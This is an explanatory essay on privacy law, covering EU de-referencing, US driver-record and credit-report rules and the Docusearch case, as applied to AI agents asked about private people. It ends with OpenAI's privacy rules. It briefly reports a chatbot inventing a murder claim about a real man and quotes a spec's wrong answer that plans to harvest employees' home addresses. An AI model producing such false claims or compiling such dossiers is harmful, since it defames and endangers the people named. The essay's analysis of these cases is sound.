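An agent's developer faces the same choice of scope. A rule against giving out private individuals' home addresses would hinder the homeowner only in unusual cases, such as the missing deposit. A broader rule against giving out personal information would also cover the contractor's license record and his customers' reviews, so the homeowner would have to persuade the agent to make an exception even for a routine check.

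## Name searches on Google: a company applies the balance

In Britain and India, legislators wrote the privacy rules that officials apply to written requests. In the European Union, Google, a private company, has done similar work since 2014. People can ask Google to remove a page from the results of searches for their name, and Google must then decide whether their privacy outweighs the public's interest in finding the page. The removal, which lawyers call de-referencing and Google calls delisting, leaves the page itself online.

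### An old debt in a newspaper archive

In early 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two announcements of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Twelve years later a Google search for his name still led to both pages, although the debt proceedings had ended years before. He asked Spain's data protection agency to make the newspaper remove or change the pages, and to make Google stop linking to them.

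The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered the announcements to attract as many bidders as possible. But it upheld the complaint against Google, and Google challenged that decision in court. The Spanish judges referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014).

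Google argued that it could not be responsible for the personal data in its index, because it indexes everything on the web without picking out such data. It also said people should take complaints to the publisher, who put the information online and can judge whether that was lawful.

The court rejected both arguments because a search on a name gives any user "a structured overview" of the information about that person on the internet, and so "a more or less detailed profile". Without the search engine, people could have connected those facts only with great difficulty, if at all. The US Supreme Court made a similar point about practical obscurity in 1989, but that case concerned rap sheets the FBI had compiled in advance, whereas Google assembles a new overview whenever someone types a name.

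The court concluded that listing a page under someone's name can intrude on privacy more than publishing the page does. A newspaper can also rely on legal protections for journalism that a search engine apparently cannot. For these reasons, the newspaper could keep the announcements online while Google removed the links. Costeja González also did not have to approach the newspaper first, because other sites can easily copy a page and some of their owners are not subject to European law.

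### Why privacy normally wins

The court applied an older version of the legitimate interests test that British officials use, but it set a default outcome. The subject's rights override, "as a rule", both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the subject's name. The public's interest prevails only for particular reasons, such as the subject's role in public life. The subject doesn't have to show that the link is harmful. Even accurate, lawfully published information can become "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" over time.

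Costeja González's announcements were 16 years old by then and sensitive for his private life. The court saw no special reason for the public to find them by searching his name, but left the Spanish judges to confirm this.

In its judgment, the court doesn't really explain why privacy should normally outweigh the public's interest. It might have been less sure if it had considered a few of the many fair reasons people have to look each other up. De-referencing removes a page only from searches for the person's name, so a historian of Catalan property auctions can still find the announcements. That is the best defense of the rule, but a homeowner who knows only a contractor's name is unlikely to find a page that no longer appears under it.

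The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the older law in 2018, strengthened the subject's position. Someone who objected to a link used to need "compelling legitimate grounds". Now the subject only has to give grounds relating to their own situation, and the search engine needs compelling grounds to keep the link, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020). The board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators.

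### How Google decides

Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* asks applicants to fill in a web form with the exact address of each page, the name that people search for, how the page relates to the applicant, and why Google should remove it. Applicants need a connection to a European country, such as citizenship or residence. Someone with legal authority can apply on their behalf.

Google's transparency report, *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, described a manual review of every request. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* now describes an automated first stage that identifies straightforward requests software can decide. Reviewers, including outside contractors, handle the rest and pass difficult cases to senior staff and lawyers.

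The reviewers first check that the request is complete, that the applicant has a European connection, and that the page both names the applicant and appears in a search for that name. They then weigh the applicant's privacy against the public interest, using the applicant's account, the page and whatever else is public. They don't hear from a searcher, because no particular searcher is involved.

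The table combines the main factors that the EDPB and Google have published.

| Factor | Favors removing the link | Favors keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Public role | A private individual | A politician, senior official or other public figure |
| Subject matter | Private life, or a bare listing of contact details | Professional life |
| Age | The applicant was a child at the time | The applicant was an adult |
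| Accuracy | Wrong or plainly out of date | Still correct |
| Sensitivity | Solely about health, religion, sexual orientation or similar matters | The applicant wrote the page |
| Time | An old event with no present importance | A recent event |
| Crime | A minor offense long ago, a spent conviction or an acquittal | A serious offense |

None of these factors settles a request alone. The EDPB's factsheet *Search engine delisting* (2026) gives the example of an adult who asks a search engine to remove a link to an embarrassing forum post they wrote at 14. Although the applicant wrote the post, the search engine should normally remove the link because of their age at the time.

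If Google agrees, it stops showing the page in searches that include the applicant's name. In Google's example, an article about John Smith's trip to Paris would disappear from a search for "john smith" but not from one for "trip to paris". The removal applies to Google's European sites and to any search from the applicant's country. Someone searching from Chicago would normally still see the link.

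If Google refuses, it sends a brief explanation, and the applicant can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court.

### What the totals show

By mid-February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses, according to its transparency report. It had decided on about 5.9 million of the addresses and removed 51.3 percent of those from name searches. In the last year of that period, people submitted roughly 816,000 addresses, or nearly 16,000 a week. Polskie Radio reports nearly 24,200 requests from Poland in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before, with about half approved.

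Google's refusals include duplicates, broken addresses and pages that the applicant could have hidden by another route. The headline figures don't separate these, so they don't show how often Google found a strong public interest.

Private individuals have made about 91 percent of removal requests since 2016, and officials and politicians less than 2 percent. Mrkoll.se, a Swedish service for looking people up, has lost the most links. Google removed about three-quarters of the URLs submitted from it and 86 percent of those from a French telephone directory, but only about a third of those from YouTube. Google usually sees no public interest in pages that only list someone's contact details. The contractor's home address would often come from a page like that.

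Google also publishes short accounts of individual decisions:

- An Austrian student had faced legal proceedings, which were later dropped, over prohibited nationalist lyrics on an invitation to a fraternity event. Google removed all 12 links because he or she had been a student at the time and wasn't politically active.
- A Belgian had received a seven-year sentence in 2006 for raping and sexually abusing a relative and two other minors. Google kept four of five links, citing the severity of the crime, the sentence and the time since it ended. It asked for more information about the fifth.
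- A Bulgarian politician wanted to remove 11 pages about allegedly illegal professional conduct, some of which mentioned the politician's sexual orientation. Google kept them all because the politician still held a public role, and noted that he or she had already discussed the subject in a book.

These results seem reasonable, but a sentence or two of reasons gives the next applicant little guidance. The Belgian account leaves it unclear how much more time would have been enough.

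### What later courts added

In *GC and Others* (2019), the CJEU ruled on links to sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. A search engine asked to remove such a link must consider whether keeping it is "strictly necessary" for the freedom of information of people who might search for that name. This standard is stricter than the one for an ordinary page, but a link can still meet it, especially if the person is a public figure.

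The same judgment dealt with reports from early in a criminal case that no longer match its outcome. Even if the links stay, Google must arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, with pages about the outcome first. An agent could easily follow the same rule. If it mentions the contractor's arrest at all, it should first say that prosecutors dropped the charge.

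In *TU and RE* (2022), a couple connected with several investment companies said that articles criticizing the companies contained false claims. The CJEU held that the applicant must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. Applicants need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and don't have to win a case against the publisher first. Google doesn't have to investigate for them. If the evidence isn't clear enough, Google can refuse to delist the articles, and the applicant can take the dispute to a regulator or court.

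This protects publishers from people who simply deny whatever a newspaper has printed, but it is hard on someone who has to prove that something, such as a private conversation, never happened.

In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), England's High Court showed how much can depend on the applicant's later life. Two businessmen wanted Google to remove links to reports of their old convictions. Both convictions were "spent", meaning that enough time had passed for English law to treat the men as if they had never been convicted. The judge, Mark Warby, kept their names secret so that the case would not publicize their convictions.

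NT1 had received four years in prison for conspiracy to account falsely. He had never accepted his guilt, had misled the public and the court, and was still in business. Warby refused his claim because he found that the reports could still help people avoid being misled by him. NT2 had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to carry out surveillance and received six months. He was sorry, he now worked in a very different field, and nothing suggested he would offend again. Warby ordered Google to remove links to 11 publications, one of which had wrongly suggested that NT2 made money from the crime and hid it from creditors.

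An agent could sensibly ask whether an old offense bears on what the contractor does now. A fraud against past customers matters if he still takes deposits, however long ago it was, but a youthful conviction for damaging a bus shelter doesn't.

The weight Warby gave to remorse is harder to copy. A wrongly convicted man who has maintained his innocence ever since would look rather like NT1. Warby had heard evidence from both claimants and could judge their honesty. Google's reviewers have only a web form, and an agent would have even less, since the contractor isn't there.

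### Who should judge, and who gets heard

Much of the press attacked the 2014 ruling as censorship. One complaint was that a private company now decides what the public can easily find. Google's study, *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, says that the ruling requires search engines to determine whether privacy outweighs access to lawful information. Another worry is that Google has an incentive to grant requests, because losing one link barely affects it, while refusing a request can lead to a complaint or a lawsuit.

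But it is hard to see who else could decide these requests. No court or regulator could properly review 16,000 web addresses a week, and requiring everyone to go to court first would leave most private individuals with no remedy. Google also already chose which pages to show first, so it was never a neutral channel. The arrangement is tolerable mainly because an independent body can correct Google's decisions, though that works much better for some people than for others.

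Publishers are poorly placed to contest a removal. According to the EDPB, search engines generally don't need to tell a website that they have removed a link to it. The EDPB's guidelines also endorse an earlier statement by regulators that routine notices of this kind have no legal basis. Google still notifies website owners where it can, and they can ask it to reconsider. But to protect applicants, it no longer shares any personal data about them, so a newspaper may learn that Google has removed a link to an article without learning which of the people in it complained. That makes it hard for an editor to argue that the public needs to know about that person.

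Searchers have no part in the process and usually can't tell that a result is missing. Under the European system, wrongful removals therefore mostly go unnoticed, while wrongful refusals reach regulators because applicants complain about them. FOIA has the opposite bias, since only the requester can appeal. The original page stays online, which partly makes up for a wrongful removal, but this only helps people who know enough to search for something other than the name.

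### An agent in Google's position

An AI agent is more like Google than like a government office. Private companies run both, and both answer huge numbers of questions about named people, mostly from material that others published. The CJEU's reasoning about profiles seems to apply even more strongly to an agent, because it can give the requester a finished profile instead of a list of links.

An agent has an advantage over Google because requesters often tell it why they are asking, even if it can't verify the reason. Google never learns why anyone is searching, so it has to weigh the interests of everybody who might search for the name and show the link to all of them or none. The agent could tell the homeowner about a builder's old fraud conviction but not tell a neighbor who is just curious.

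The larger difference is the subject's role. De-referencing begins when the subject objects, and Costeja González could object because he could search for his own name and see what everyone else saw. The contractor could ask an agent about himself, but he might get a quite different answer from the one the homeowner gets. Relying on subjects to complain therefore protects them much less when an agent holds the information.

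Agents could also undo removals that people have already won. The EDPB notes that a page delisted from searches for a person's name may still appear in searches for other words. Few people would search that way, but an agent checking a European contractor might run a dozen searches on his trade, his town and his old company, find a delisted article about him, and report it under his name. The article would give no sign that Google had removed it from results for his name, so the agent would have to judge its age and relevance for itself.

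A developer could still borrow the idea of a standing objection. If the contractor proved his identity and explained that a violent relative was looking for him, the developer could stop its agent from giving his address to anyone, but it would have to do so without blocking everyone who shares his name. Google avoids that problem by removing particular pages, but an agent may find the same address on a page that nobody has reported.

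### False answers from chatbots

A chatbot can also produce a damaging claim that no web page contains. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI's ChatGPT had falsely said a Norwegian man murdered two of his children and went to prison. The answer gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the complaint.

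Noyb argues that the answer broke the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Jansen raises the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all, and suggests that this depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. That distinction seems sensible, because someone who asks who a man is and reads that he killed his children has good reason to take it as fact, unlike someone who asked the chatbot to write a story.

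De-referencing offers little help to the Norwegian man. Google can remove a link and check that it has gone. Because a chatbot writes a new answer each time, a false claim that disappears from one answer may return in another. Blocking every answer about his name would probably work, but it would also hide true information about him and anyone else with the same name.

The burden of proof from *TU and RE* also fits badly. An applicant can reasonably be required to disprove a newspaper article, because a journalist presumably had some reason for writing it, but an invented claim has no such basis. The company should have to show where a claim came from. An agent that searches the web can do this as it works by citing a source for each serious claim about the contractor and leaving out any claim it can't trace.

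## Access for permitted purposes: driver records, credit reports and the Docusearch case

American law allows access to driver records and credit reports only for purposes that Congress has listed for each kind of record. Under FOIA, by contrast, the requester's reasons don't matter, and Google never learns them.

The weakness of a permitted-purpose rule is that people lie about their purpose. Congress wrote the rule for driver records after a murderer lied to get an address.

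### The murder of Rebecca Schaeffer

In June 1989, 19-year-old Robert Bardo walked into a detective agency in Tucson, Arizona, with a signed publicity photograph of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. He said she was an old friend and he wanted to send her a gift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Records Led Suspect to Actress-Victim*. The Los Angeles Times (2024) later reported that he got the idea of hiring someone from a story about the man who stabbed another actress, Theresa Saldana. For $250, the agency had a contact in California find Schaeffer's address in the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) records. On July 18, Bardo shot her dead at the door of her apartment building.

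California already asked requesters for a reason. Anyone could request a record for as little as $1 by filling in a form with their identity, the name of the person they were asking about, their reason, and how they would use the information. A DMV spokesman said that staff would accept a class reunion as a reason, but not anger about an obscene gesture or a wish to meet a driver socially. The public made more than 16 million requests in a year, and officials conceded that people could lie on the form. Bardo's story about a gift is similar to the reunion example, so staff who heard it might well have accepted it.

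California responded by closing home addresses in DMV records to everyone except courts, police and other government agencies, according to the Daily Journal's *Shut Out*. Congress chose a less restrictive rule five years later.

### The Driver's Privacy Protection Act

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 (title 18 of the U.S. Code) bars state motor vehicle departments from knowingly disclosing personal information, such as names, addresses and telephone numbers, unless one of 14 exceptions applies. The table groups these exceptions.

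| Kind of use | What the Act permits |
|---|---|
| Government | The work of any agency, court or police force; other uses that state law authorizes for driving or public safety |
| Vehicles | Safety, theft, emissions, recalls and market research; notices to owners of towed cars; private toll roads; checks on commercial drivers |
| Business | Checking details that a person gave the business and, if they are wrong, finding the right ones to prevent fraud, collect a debt or take legal action; insurers' claims, fraud and pricing work |
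| Legal disputes | Court and agency proceedings, including serving papers and investigating before a lawsuit; licensed investigators, but only for a purpose on this list |
| Research | Studies that neither publish the personal details nor use them to contact anyone |
| Consent | Individual requests, bulk marketing and other uses that the driver has agreed to |

Sending a gift to an old friend is not a permitted purpose, and hiring an investigator doesn't make it one. Photographs, Social Security numbers and medical details get more protection. Without the driver's consent, a state can release them only for government work, legal proceedings, insurance and checks on commercial drivers.

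A homeowner who only wanted to know where a contractor lives would have no listed purpose. If the contractor vanished with the deposit, the homeowner could ask for his address to sue him, although the state would not have to provide it. The Act also addresses Justice Kennedy's concern in the Foster photographs case that a release to one person is a release to everyone. Someone who receives a driver's details can generally pass them on only for a listed use, and must keep a record for five years of who received them and why.

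When a request fits none of the Act's exceptions, a state may mail a copy of it to the driver and release the information only if the driver agrees.

The Act bans false statements made to get someone's details, and anyone who knowingly breaks it faces a criminal fine. The driver can also sue anyone who knowingly obtained, disclosed or used the details for an improper purpose. The U.S. Code sets minimum damages at $2,500 and allows punitive damages for willful or reckless violations. A state department that routinely ignores the Act can face a penalty of up to $5,000 a day.

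### Credit reports and certified purposes

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies the same idea to private companies. It covers consumer reporting agencies, which include the credit bureaus and companies that sell background checks for lending, hiring and renting. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* lets them supply a report in a fixed set of circumstances "and no other". The main ones are a court order, the subject's written instructions, and uses connected with credit, employment, insurance or a government license. A looser category covers a "legitimate business need" connected with a transaction that the subject initiated.

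It isn't obvious that the homeowner qualifies. Hiring someone to rebuild a kitchen may not count as employment, and the homeowner, rather than the contractor, probably started the transaction. The simplest route is to ask the contractor to authorize a report in writing, which also means he knows about it.

The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires users of credit reports to identify themselves, certify their purpose, and certify that they will use the report for nothing else. The reporting agency must then make a reasonable effort to verify a new user's identity and stated uses. It must refuse the request if it has reasonable grounds to think the user has some other purpose. A company that buys reports to resell them must tell the agency who the final user is and what that user's purpose is.

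A user of credit reports can give a "general or specific certification". Presumably a bank can certify once that it will order reports only for loan applications, and then order thousands. This is practical, but it also means that an employee who looks up a former girlfriend doesn't have to invent a reason for that search.

The subject has more rights here than under FOIA. The contractor could ask an agency for his file and for the names of everyone who had obtained a report on him in the past year, or the past two years if the purpose was employment. An employer generally needs his written permission before ordering a report, and must give him a copy before rejecting him because of it, so he would have a chance to point out that the arrest was somebody else's. Anyone who lies to get a report can go to prison for up to two years under the U.S. Code's *Obtaining information under false pretenses*.

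### How lawyers stretched a listed purpose

A requester who tells the truth can still get information for a purpose legislators didn't have in mind. In 2006, car buyers in South Carolina complained to lawyers that dealers were charging them illegal administrative fees. The lawyers asked the state's DMV for the names and addresses of recent buyers, citing the exception for legal proceedings, and sued 51 dealers on behalf of four customers.

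The lawsuit soon grew to eight customers and 324 dealers. Many dealers objected that none of the eight had bought a car from them, so the lawyers needed more customers. They made further requests, citing the same exception each time, and the DMV granted all of them. In 2007 the lawyers wrote to more than 34,000 buyers. The letters were headed "ADVERTISING MATERIAL", explained the lawsuit, and enclosed a card for anyone who wanted to join. One recipient, Edward Maracich, was the director of sales and marketing at one of the dealerships. He and two others sued the lawyers for misusing their driver records.

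The exception covers use "in connection with" any legal proceeding, including "investigation in anticipation of litigation". In *Maracich v. Spears* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that this does not cover lawyers finding clients. Justice Kennedy wrote that the phrase needs a limit because almost anything can be connected with a lawsuit. He cited an earlier case in which a defense lawyer obtained a prosecutor's home address from a DMV and sent her a harassing letter. The lawyer argued, unsuccessfully, that this was a use in connection with the prosecution.

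Kennedy found the limit in the rest of the Act. Its examples of legal uses, such as serving papers and enforcing judgments, are things a lawyer does for a court or an existing client, while recruiting clients is a business transaction. A separate exception allows bulk solicitation only with the driver's consent. The exception for legal proceedings also gives access to medical details and Social Security numbers, which Congress probably did not want lawyers to use to find clients. He sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the letters' "predominant purpose" was solicitation.

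Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Scalia, Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the lawyers had done what the text allowed. She agreed that the exception needed a limit, but would have required only that the use be tied to a concrete case between identified parties. The lawyers used the letters both to gather evidence about the fees and to recruit clients, and she questioned how a court could decide which purpose was predominant. In her example, a hit-and-run victim's lawyer traces another driver hit by the same car. That driver is both a witness and a possible client, so one phone call might be both an investigation and a solicitation.

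Ginsburg also thought the penalty was out of proportion. Paying 34,000 recipients $2,500 each would come to $85 million, and she put the full claim at about $200 million. Yet the lawsuit against the dealers had established that they broke state law, and more than 30,000 overcharged buyers had received money.

Kennedy's reading fits the Act's treatment of marketing better, but Ginsburg's test would be much easier for a holder to apply. A clerk can check whether a lawsuit exists, but would have to judge a letter that nobody has written yet to determine the requester's predominant purpose. Ginsburg's test can still allow misuse, though, since the lawyer who harassed the prosecutor also had a real case.

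The lower courts had apparently accepted that the first two requests were proper, because the lawyers were still finding out whether the fees were common. Kennedy pointed out that using the same names later for solicitation could still break the law. An agent can't separate obtaining information from using it in this way, because once it gives the homeowner the contractor's address for a lawsuit, it can't stop the homeowner from driving there to shout at him instead.

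### The Docusearch case

Liam Youens never had to stretch a listed purpose to cover his request. The New Hampshire Supreme Court described his case in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003). On July 29, 1999, he used the website of Docusearch, a Florida information broker, to buy Amy Lynn Boyer's date of birth for $20. He gave his name, his New Hampshire address and a phone number. One of Docusearch's owners called him that day, probably to verify the order.

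Docusearch sent Youens birth dates for several women named Amy Boyer, but none was the woman he was looking for. He supplied her home address to help with the search and ordered her Social Security number for $45. Docusearch got the number from a credit reporting agency, in a "credit header", the identifying details at the top of a credit report.

Youens then paid $109 to find out where Boyer worked. The first search failed and he ordered another. On September 6 he also paid $30 for a search using Boyer's Social Security number, which produced her home address the next day. On September 8 Docusearch told him where she worked. A subcontractor, Michele Gambino, had phoned Boyer, lied about who was calling and why, and got Boyer to say where she worked. Gambino didn't know why the client wanted the information.

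On October 15 Youens drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her as she left, and killed himself. He had paid Docusearch $204, after one refund. Police found that he had run a website that referred to stalking and killing her.

Helen Remsburg, who administered Boyer's estate, sued Docusearch in federal court. The judge asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court whether a broker owes any legal duty to the person whose information it sells.

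People normally have no duty to protect others from a stranger's crimes, because they can assume that others will obey the law. But New Hampshire makes an exception for someone whose own conduct creates an unreasonable risk of crime, including an "especial temptation and opportunity" for it. The court applied that exception to brokers because stalking and identity theft were foreseeable. Stalkers sometimes hire investigators to find their victims, and about one million women and 371,000 men were stalked in the United States each year. Identity thieves use Social Security numbers and had more than 100,000 victims a year. The court therefore required brokers to take reasonable care when disclosing someone's personal information to a client, especially when the broker "does not know the client or the client's purpose".

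The duty is limited. The court did not forbid such sales, make brokers responsible for every crime that follows, rule that Docusearch had been careless, or explain what reasonable care involves. It left open a privacy claim over the Social Security number and allowed a consumer protection claim over Gambino's deceptive call. It rejected the estate's claim for intrusion over Boyer's work address, because anyone could see her going to work, and its claim that Docusearch had exploited her name, because the company sold information and did not trade on her reputation.

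The duty of care matters more because the court didn't consider the work address private, yet still required a broker to be careful about disclosing it. This is a better approach for an agent than asking whether a fact is public. The contractor's customers may all know which house he is working on this week, but the agent should still hesitate before telling a stranger who seems fixated on him.

Youens kept paying Docusearch until it told him where Boyer worked, and he killed her there five weeks later. Docusearch could have argued that he already knew where she lived and might have found her without its help. That is possible, but one more fact can matter a great deal to a dangerous person who already knows most of the others.

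### How many dangerous requesters are too many

The court's statistics show that stalking is common, but not how many of a broker's clients are stalkers. A broker or an agent needs some idea of that number to decide whether answering a request is worth the risk.

Let *p* be the fraction of requesters who are dangerous, *b* the value of answering an honest one, and *h* the harm from answering a dangerous one. If refusing counts as zero, disclosure pays only when

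(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*, which is the same as *p* < *b*/(*b* + *h*).

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, answering breaks even when about 0.1 percent of requesters (1 in 1,001) are dangerous. At that rate, 16,000 of California's 16 million yearly requests would have been dangerous. If the harm is only 10 times the benefit, as it might be for the contractor's license number, an agent could keep answering until about 9 percent of requesters were dangerous. If the harm is 100,000 times the benefit, the limit is about 1 in 100,000.

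The three quantities are hard to estimate. Most dangerous requests don't end in murder, so *h* is an average over many outcomes, including fear, harassment and no harm. Both *b* and *h* should be lower if the requester could easily get the information elsewhere. *p* depends on the question, since people who ask whether a plumber has a license are probably a safer group than people who ask where a former partner has moved.

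Still, honest users can find a sensible rule insulting, because at the break-even point 99.9 percent of the people an agent refuses would have done nothing wrong.

### What certification, logs and liability can change

A check on requesters helps if it stops a much larger share of dangerous people than of honest ones. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 people asking for an address are dangerous, and that *h* is again 1,000 times *b*. Answering everyone produces a net loss of about 40,000*b*. A check that stops 45 of the 50 but also makes a fifth of the honest people give up leaves 7,960 honest requesters and five dangerous ones. Answering them produces 7,960*b* of benefit and 5,000*b* of harm, a net gain of 2,960*b*. If the check stopped only 25 of the dangerous requesters, there would still be a net loss of about 17,000*b*.

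Certification makes requesters state a purpose and puts them at legal risk if they lie. That probably deters nosy or angry people, who have little to gain. Logs help investigators trace a requester afterward and can also reveal patterns. Youens placed five orders about one woman in less than six weeks, which might have made an attentive broker suspicious.

But neither measure does much to stop someone like Youens. He gave his real name and paid by credit card, so Docusearch had a good record of his requests, but he didn't expect to live long enough for it to matter. The requesters who get through a check may also be the most determined, in which case fewer get through but they do more harm on average.

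Liability for the holder doesn't rely on the requester fearing punishment. A broker that could be held liable for a murder has a reason to call back, ask questions and turn down a sale. It may also turn down honest clients who seem suspicious. Privacy International's *New Hampshire Supreme Court rules information brokers liable for harms* credits the Docusearch decision with making investigators regulate themselves more carefully, but doesn't measure the change.

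### How well brokers have checked

The record of enforcement against background-check companies is discouraging. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Instant Checkmate and another company of selling reports without making sure that buyers had a permissible reason. Instant Checkmate paid $525,000 to settle the charges. The privacy blogger Dissent (2014) reposted the FTC's announcement in *Two Data Brokers Settle FTC Charges That They Sold Consumer Data*.

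Nine years later the FTC accused Instant Checkmate again, along with TruthFinder, a related people-search service. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Settles with Background Report Companies for FCRA Violations and Deceptive Acts* (2023) describes charges that they gave reports to people with no permissible purpose and took no steps to ensure accuracy. They also told users that someone had a criminal or arrest record when the person had only a traffic ticket, then charged a subscription fee to see the details. The penalty this time was $5.8 million, according to *FTC Orders Data Brokers to Pay $5.8 million*.

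In these cases companies skipped the checks, so the cases don't show that the checks fail when somebody makes them. They also don't show how many buyers lied successfully, because an undetected lie doesn't lead to a complaint. The South Carolina requests are more worrying in one respect, because the lawyers stated their purpose openly and the DMV accepted it every time, even though five Supreme Court justices later thought that purpose didn't cover recruiting clients.

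Much recent enforcement concerns other duties. In July 2026 the FTC announced a proposed $2.25 million settlement with a tenant-screening company (Orrick, *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company*, 2026). The complaint treats the company as a reseller because it compiled its reports from other agencies' information. An agent that bought such reports and combined them for landlords might also count as a reseller. In February the FTC warned 13 brokers about a 2024 law that bars them from giving sensitive data to foreign adversaries, whatever the recipient's reason for wanting it.

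California relies more on registration and deletion. Brokers must register every year, report what kinds of data they collect, and disclose whether they shared data with certain groups, including developers of generative AI. They must also process deletion requests that people send through a state website. But some brokers have filed incorrect information, according to *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator. CalPrivacy can fine brokers $200 for each day an error stays in the registry. If brokers can't reliably report which groups receive their data, an outsider has little reason to trust their records of why each buyer wanted it.

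### Why an agent has fewer safeguards

An agent shares most of these systems' weaknesses but has few of their protections. It may know a user only by an email address, and nobody has certified the user's stated purpose. If the homeowner invents the missing deposit and the agent finds the contractor's address on an ordinary web page, the penalties in the two Acts probably don't apply, because the homeowner hasn't lied to a DMV or a consumer reporting agency.

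The contractor has the right to ask a credit bureau who obtained his report, but he has no similar right to ask an AI developer who has inquired about him, though the developer may keep logs of conversations. Such a right would create a new privacy problem, since he would learn which customers, reporters or former partners had been asking about him. The developer could instead look for patterns, such as one user asking about the same private person week after week, but a user who opens a new account each time would be hard to catch.

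Whether the Docusearch duty extends to an agent's developer is an open question. The argument for it is fairly strong, because an agent also discloses personal information to strangers. But Docusearch sold each fact separately and had staff who could have looked at the orders, while an agent's developer sees almost none of its answers before users do.

Business customers are easier to deal with. A developer could verify that a customer is a law firm, have it certify that it will use address searches only for serving court papers, keep records of those searches and end the contract if the firm lies. One employee could still misuse the firm's access, which is the weakness of general certification.

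The agent has little control over *p* when users are anonymous, and asking for a reason (if it should ask at all) won't change *p* much when they can lie without consequences. The agent has more control over *h*, because it can provide a business address for serving court papers, which would be much less useful to a stalker than the contractor's home address.

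## What AI developers' specifications say, and how assistants have behaved

An agent can't check a user's purpose, so its developer has to decide how much an unverified purpose should count. In published documents, OpenAI gave its models a fixed rule about private information, while Anthropic asks its model to weigh privacy against other values.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, even those that anyone could find on the web. What counts as private "depends in part on context". Models should still share facts about public figures that are "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure", and they should cite a source for personal data when they can.

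OpenAI illustrated the rule with three requests:

- A user wants the phone number and email address of the mayor of Toronto. The model should give the details of the mayor's office. If the user then asks for her personal cell phone number, the model should refuse and offer the office details again.
- A user wants a list of real estate agents who sell homes in Plano, Texas. The model should name some, with their contact details.
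- A user who hopes to propose a business partnership wants a list of everyone who works at a company called Acme, with their email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The model should refuse to share the private details and suggest a better way to approach the company.

OpenAI also gave four examples of wrong answers to these requests, three of which are refusals. In one, the model refuses to give the mayor's office number on the grounds that public figures have privacy too. OpenAI evidently worried that a strict privacy rule would make its models useless for ordinary questions.

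The fourth wrong answer is a plan to find the Acme employees. The model would collect names from LinkedIn, guess each person's email address, send test messages to see which bounced, and look up home addresses on a city property map. OpenAI didn't explain which steps were wrong. Collecting names from LinkedIn seems fairly harmless by itself, since recruiters do it every day, but finding the home addresses of an entire workforce is not.

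The Plano example suggests that the agent can give the homeowner the contractor's business number. The contractor's home address is more like the mayor's personal number, and he has a stronger claim to privacy than the mayor because he holds no public office.

His arrest is harder to classify. Court records may be public, but OpenAI's allowance for "generally public" information mentioned only public figures, and most people would call an old arrest sensitive. The rule's wording is loose enough that one model might refuse to discuss his criminal record at all, while another might treat a recent conviction for cheating customers as part of his business reputation.

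Unlike practical obscurity, OpenAI's wording can treat a home address as private however easy it is to find, which settles one problem that has troubled the courts. But a model may then refuse to repeat something the user can see on the first page of search results, which inconveniences the user and barely protects the contractor.

### Who can override the rule

The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from developers who build products on its models, and instructions from users. "Guidelines" rank lowest, and the model can drop them if the context suggests that the user wants something else. OpenAI put the privacy rule at the root level, so no message from a developer or user could cancel it.

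This makes sense because the privacy belongs to someone else. A user can waive the model's default against insults by asking for a joke at their own expense, but the homeowner has no right to waive the contractor's privacy.

A root rule also gives the contractor some protection that the market does not. OpenAI generally gives developers a lot of freedom, trusting that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition may well correct over-refusal, but it doesn't protect the contractor from over-disclosure, because he isn't a customer who can switch to a competitor.

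But a root rule applies equally to careful and careless developers. Suppose a law firm builds a tool for serving court papers and promises to use addresses for nothing else. Its instructions could not allow the assistant to provide the contractor's home address, even if OpenAI had verified the firm and checked its records. If OpenAI had put the rule at the system level instead, it could have made exceptions for particular products while still stopping developers and users from making their own.

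Root rules can also conflict with each other, in which case the model should "default to inaction". For example, a user might ask for a friend's address to send an ambulance because the friend has posted a suicide note. One root rule told the model to try to prevent imminent harm, and another told it to protect private information. Inaction would mean withholding the address. The model could still tell the user to call the emergency services, who may be able to trace the friend, but a person who had the address would probably share it.

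The contractor has no place in this chain of command. The model should ignore instructions it finds on a web page unless a higher-level instruction gives them authority, mainly because an attacker could have put them there. So if the contractor's website asked AI agents not to reveal his address, the model would not have to obey, but it could still treat the request as evidence that he considers the address private.

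### Context and good reasons

Two parts of the October 2025 text seem to conflict. In the privacy section, OpenAI said that context helps determine what is private. In a section on editing user-supplied material, it said that its restricted and sensitive content policies had no "good cause" exception, even for research that seemed legitimate. Those policies apparently include the privacy rule, because one example in the editing section involves a file of people's phone numbers.

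The two statements are compatible if the model first determines whether the information is private in this context and, if it is, refuses regardless of the reason.

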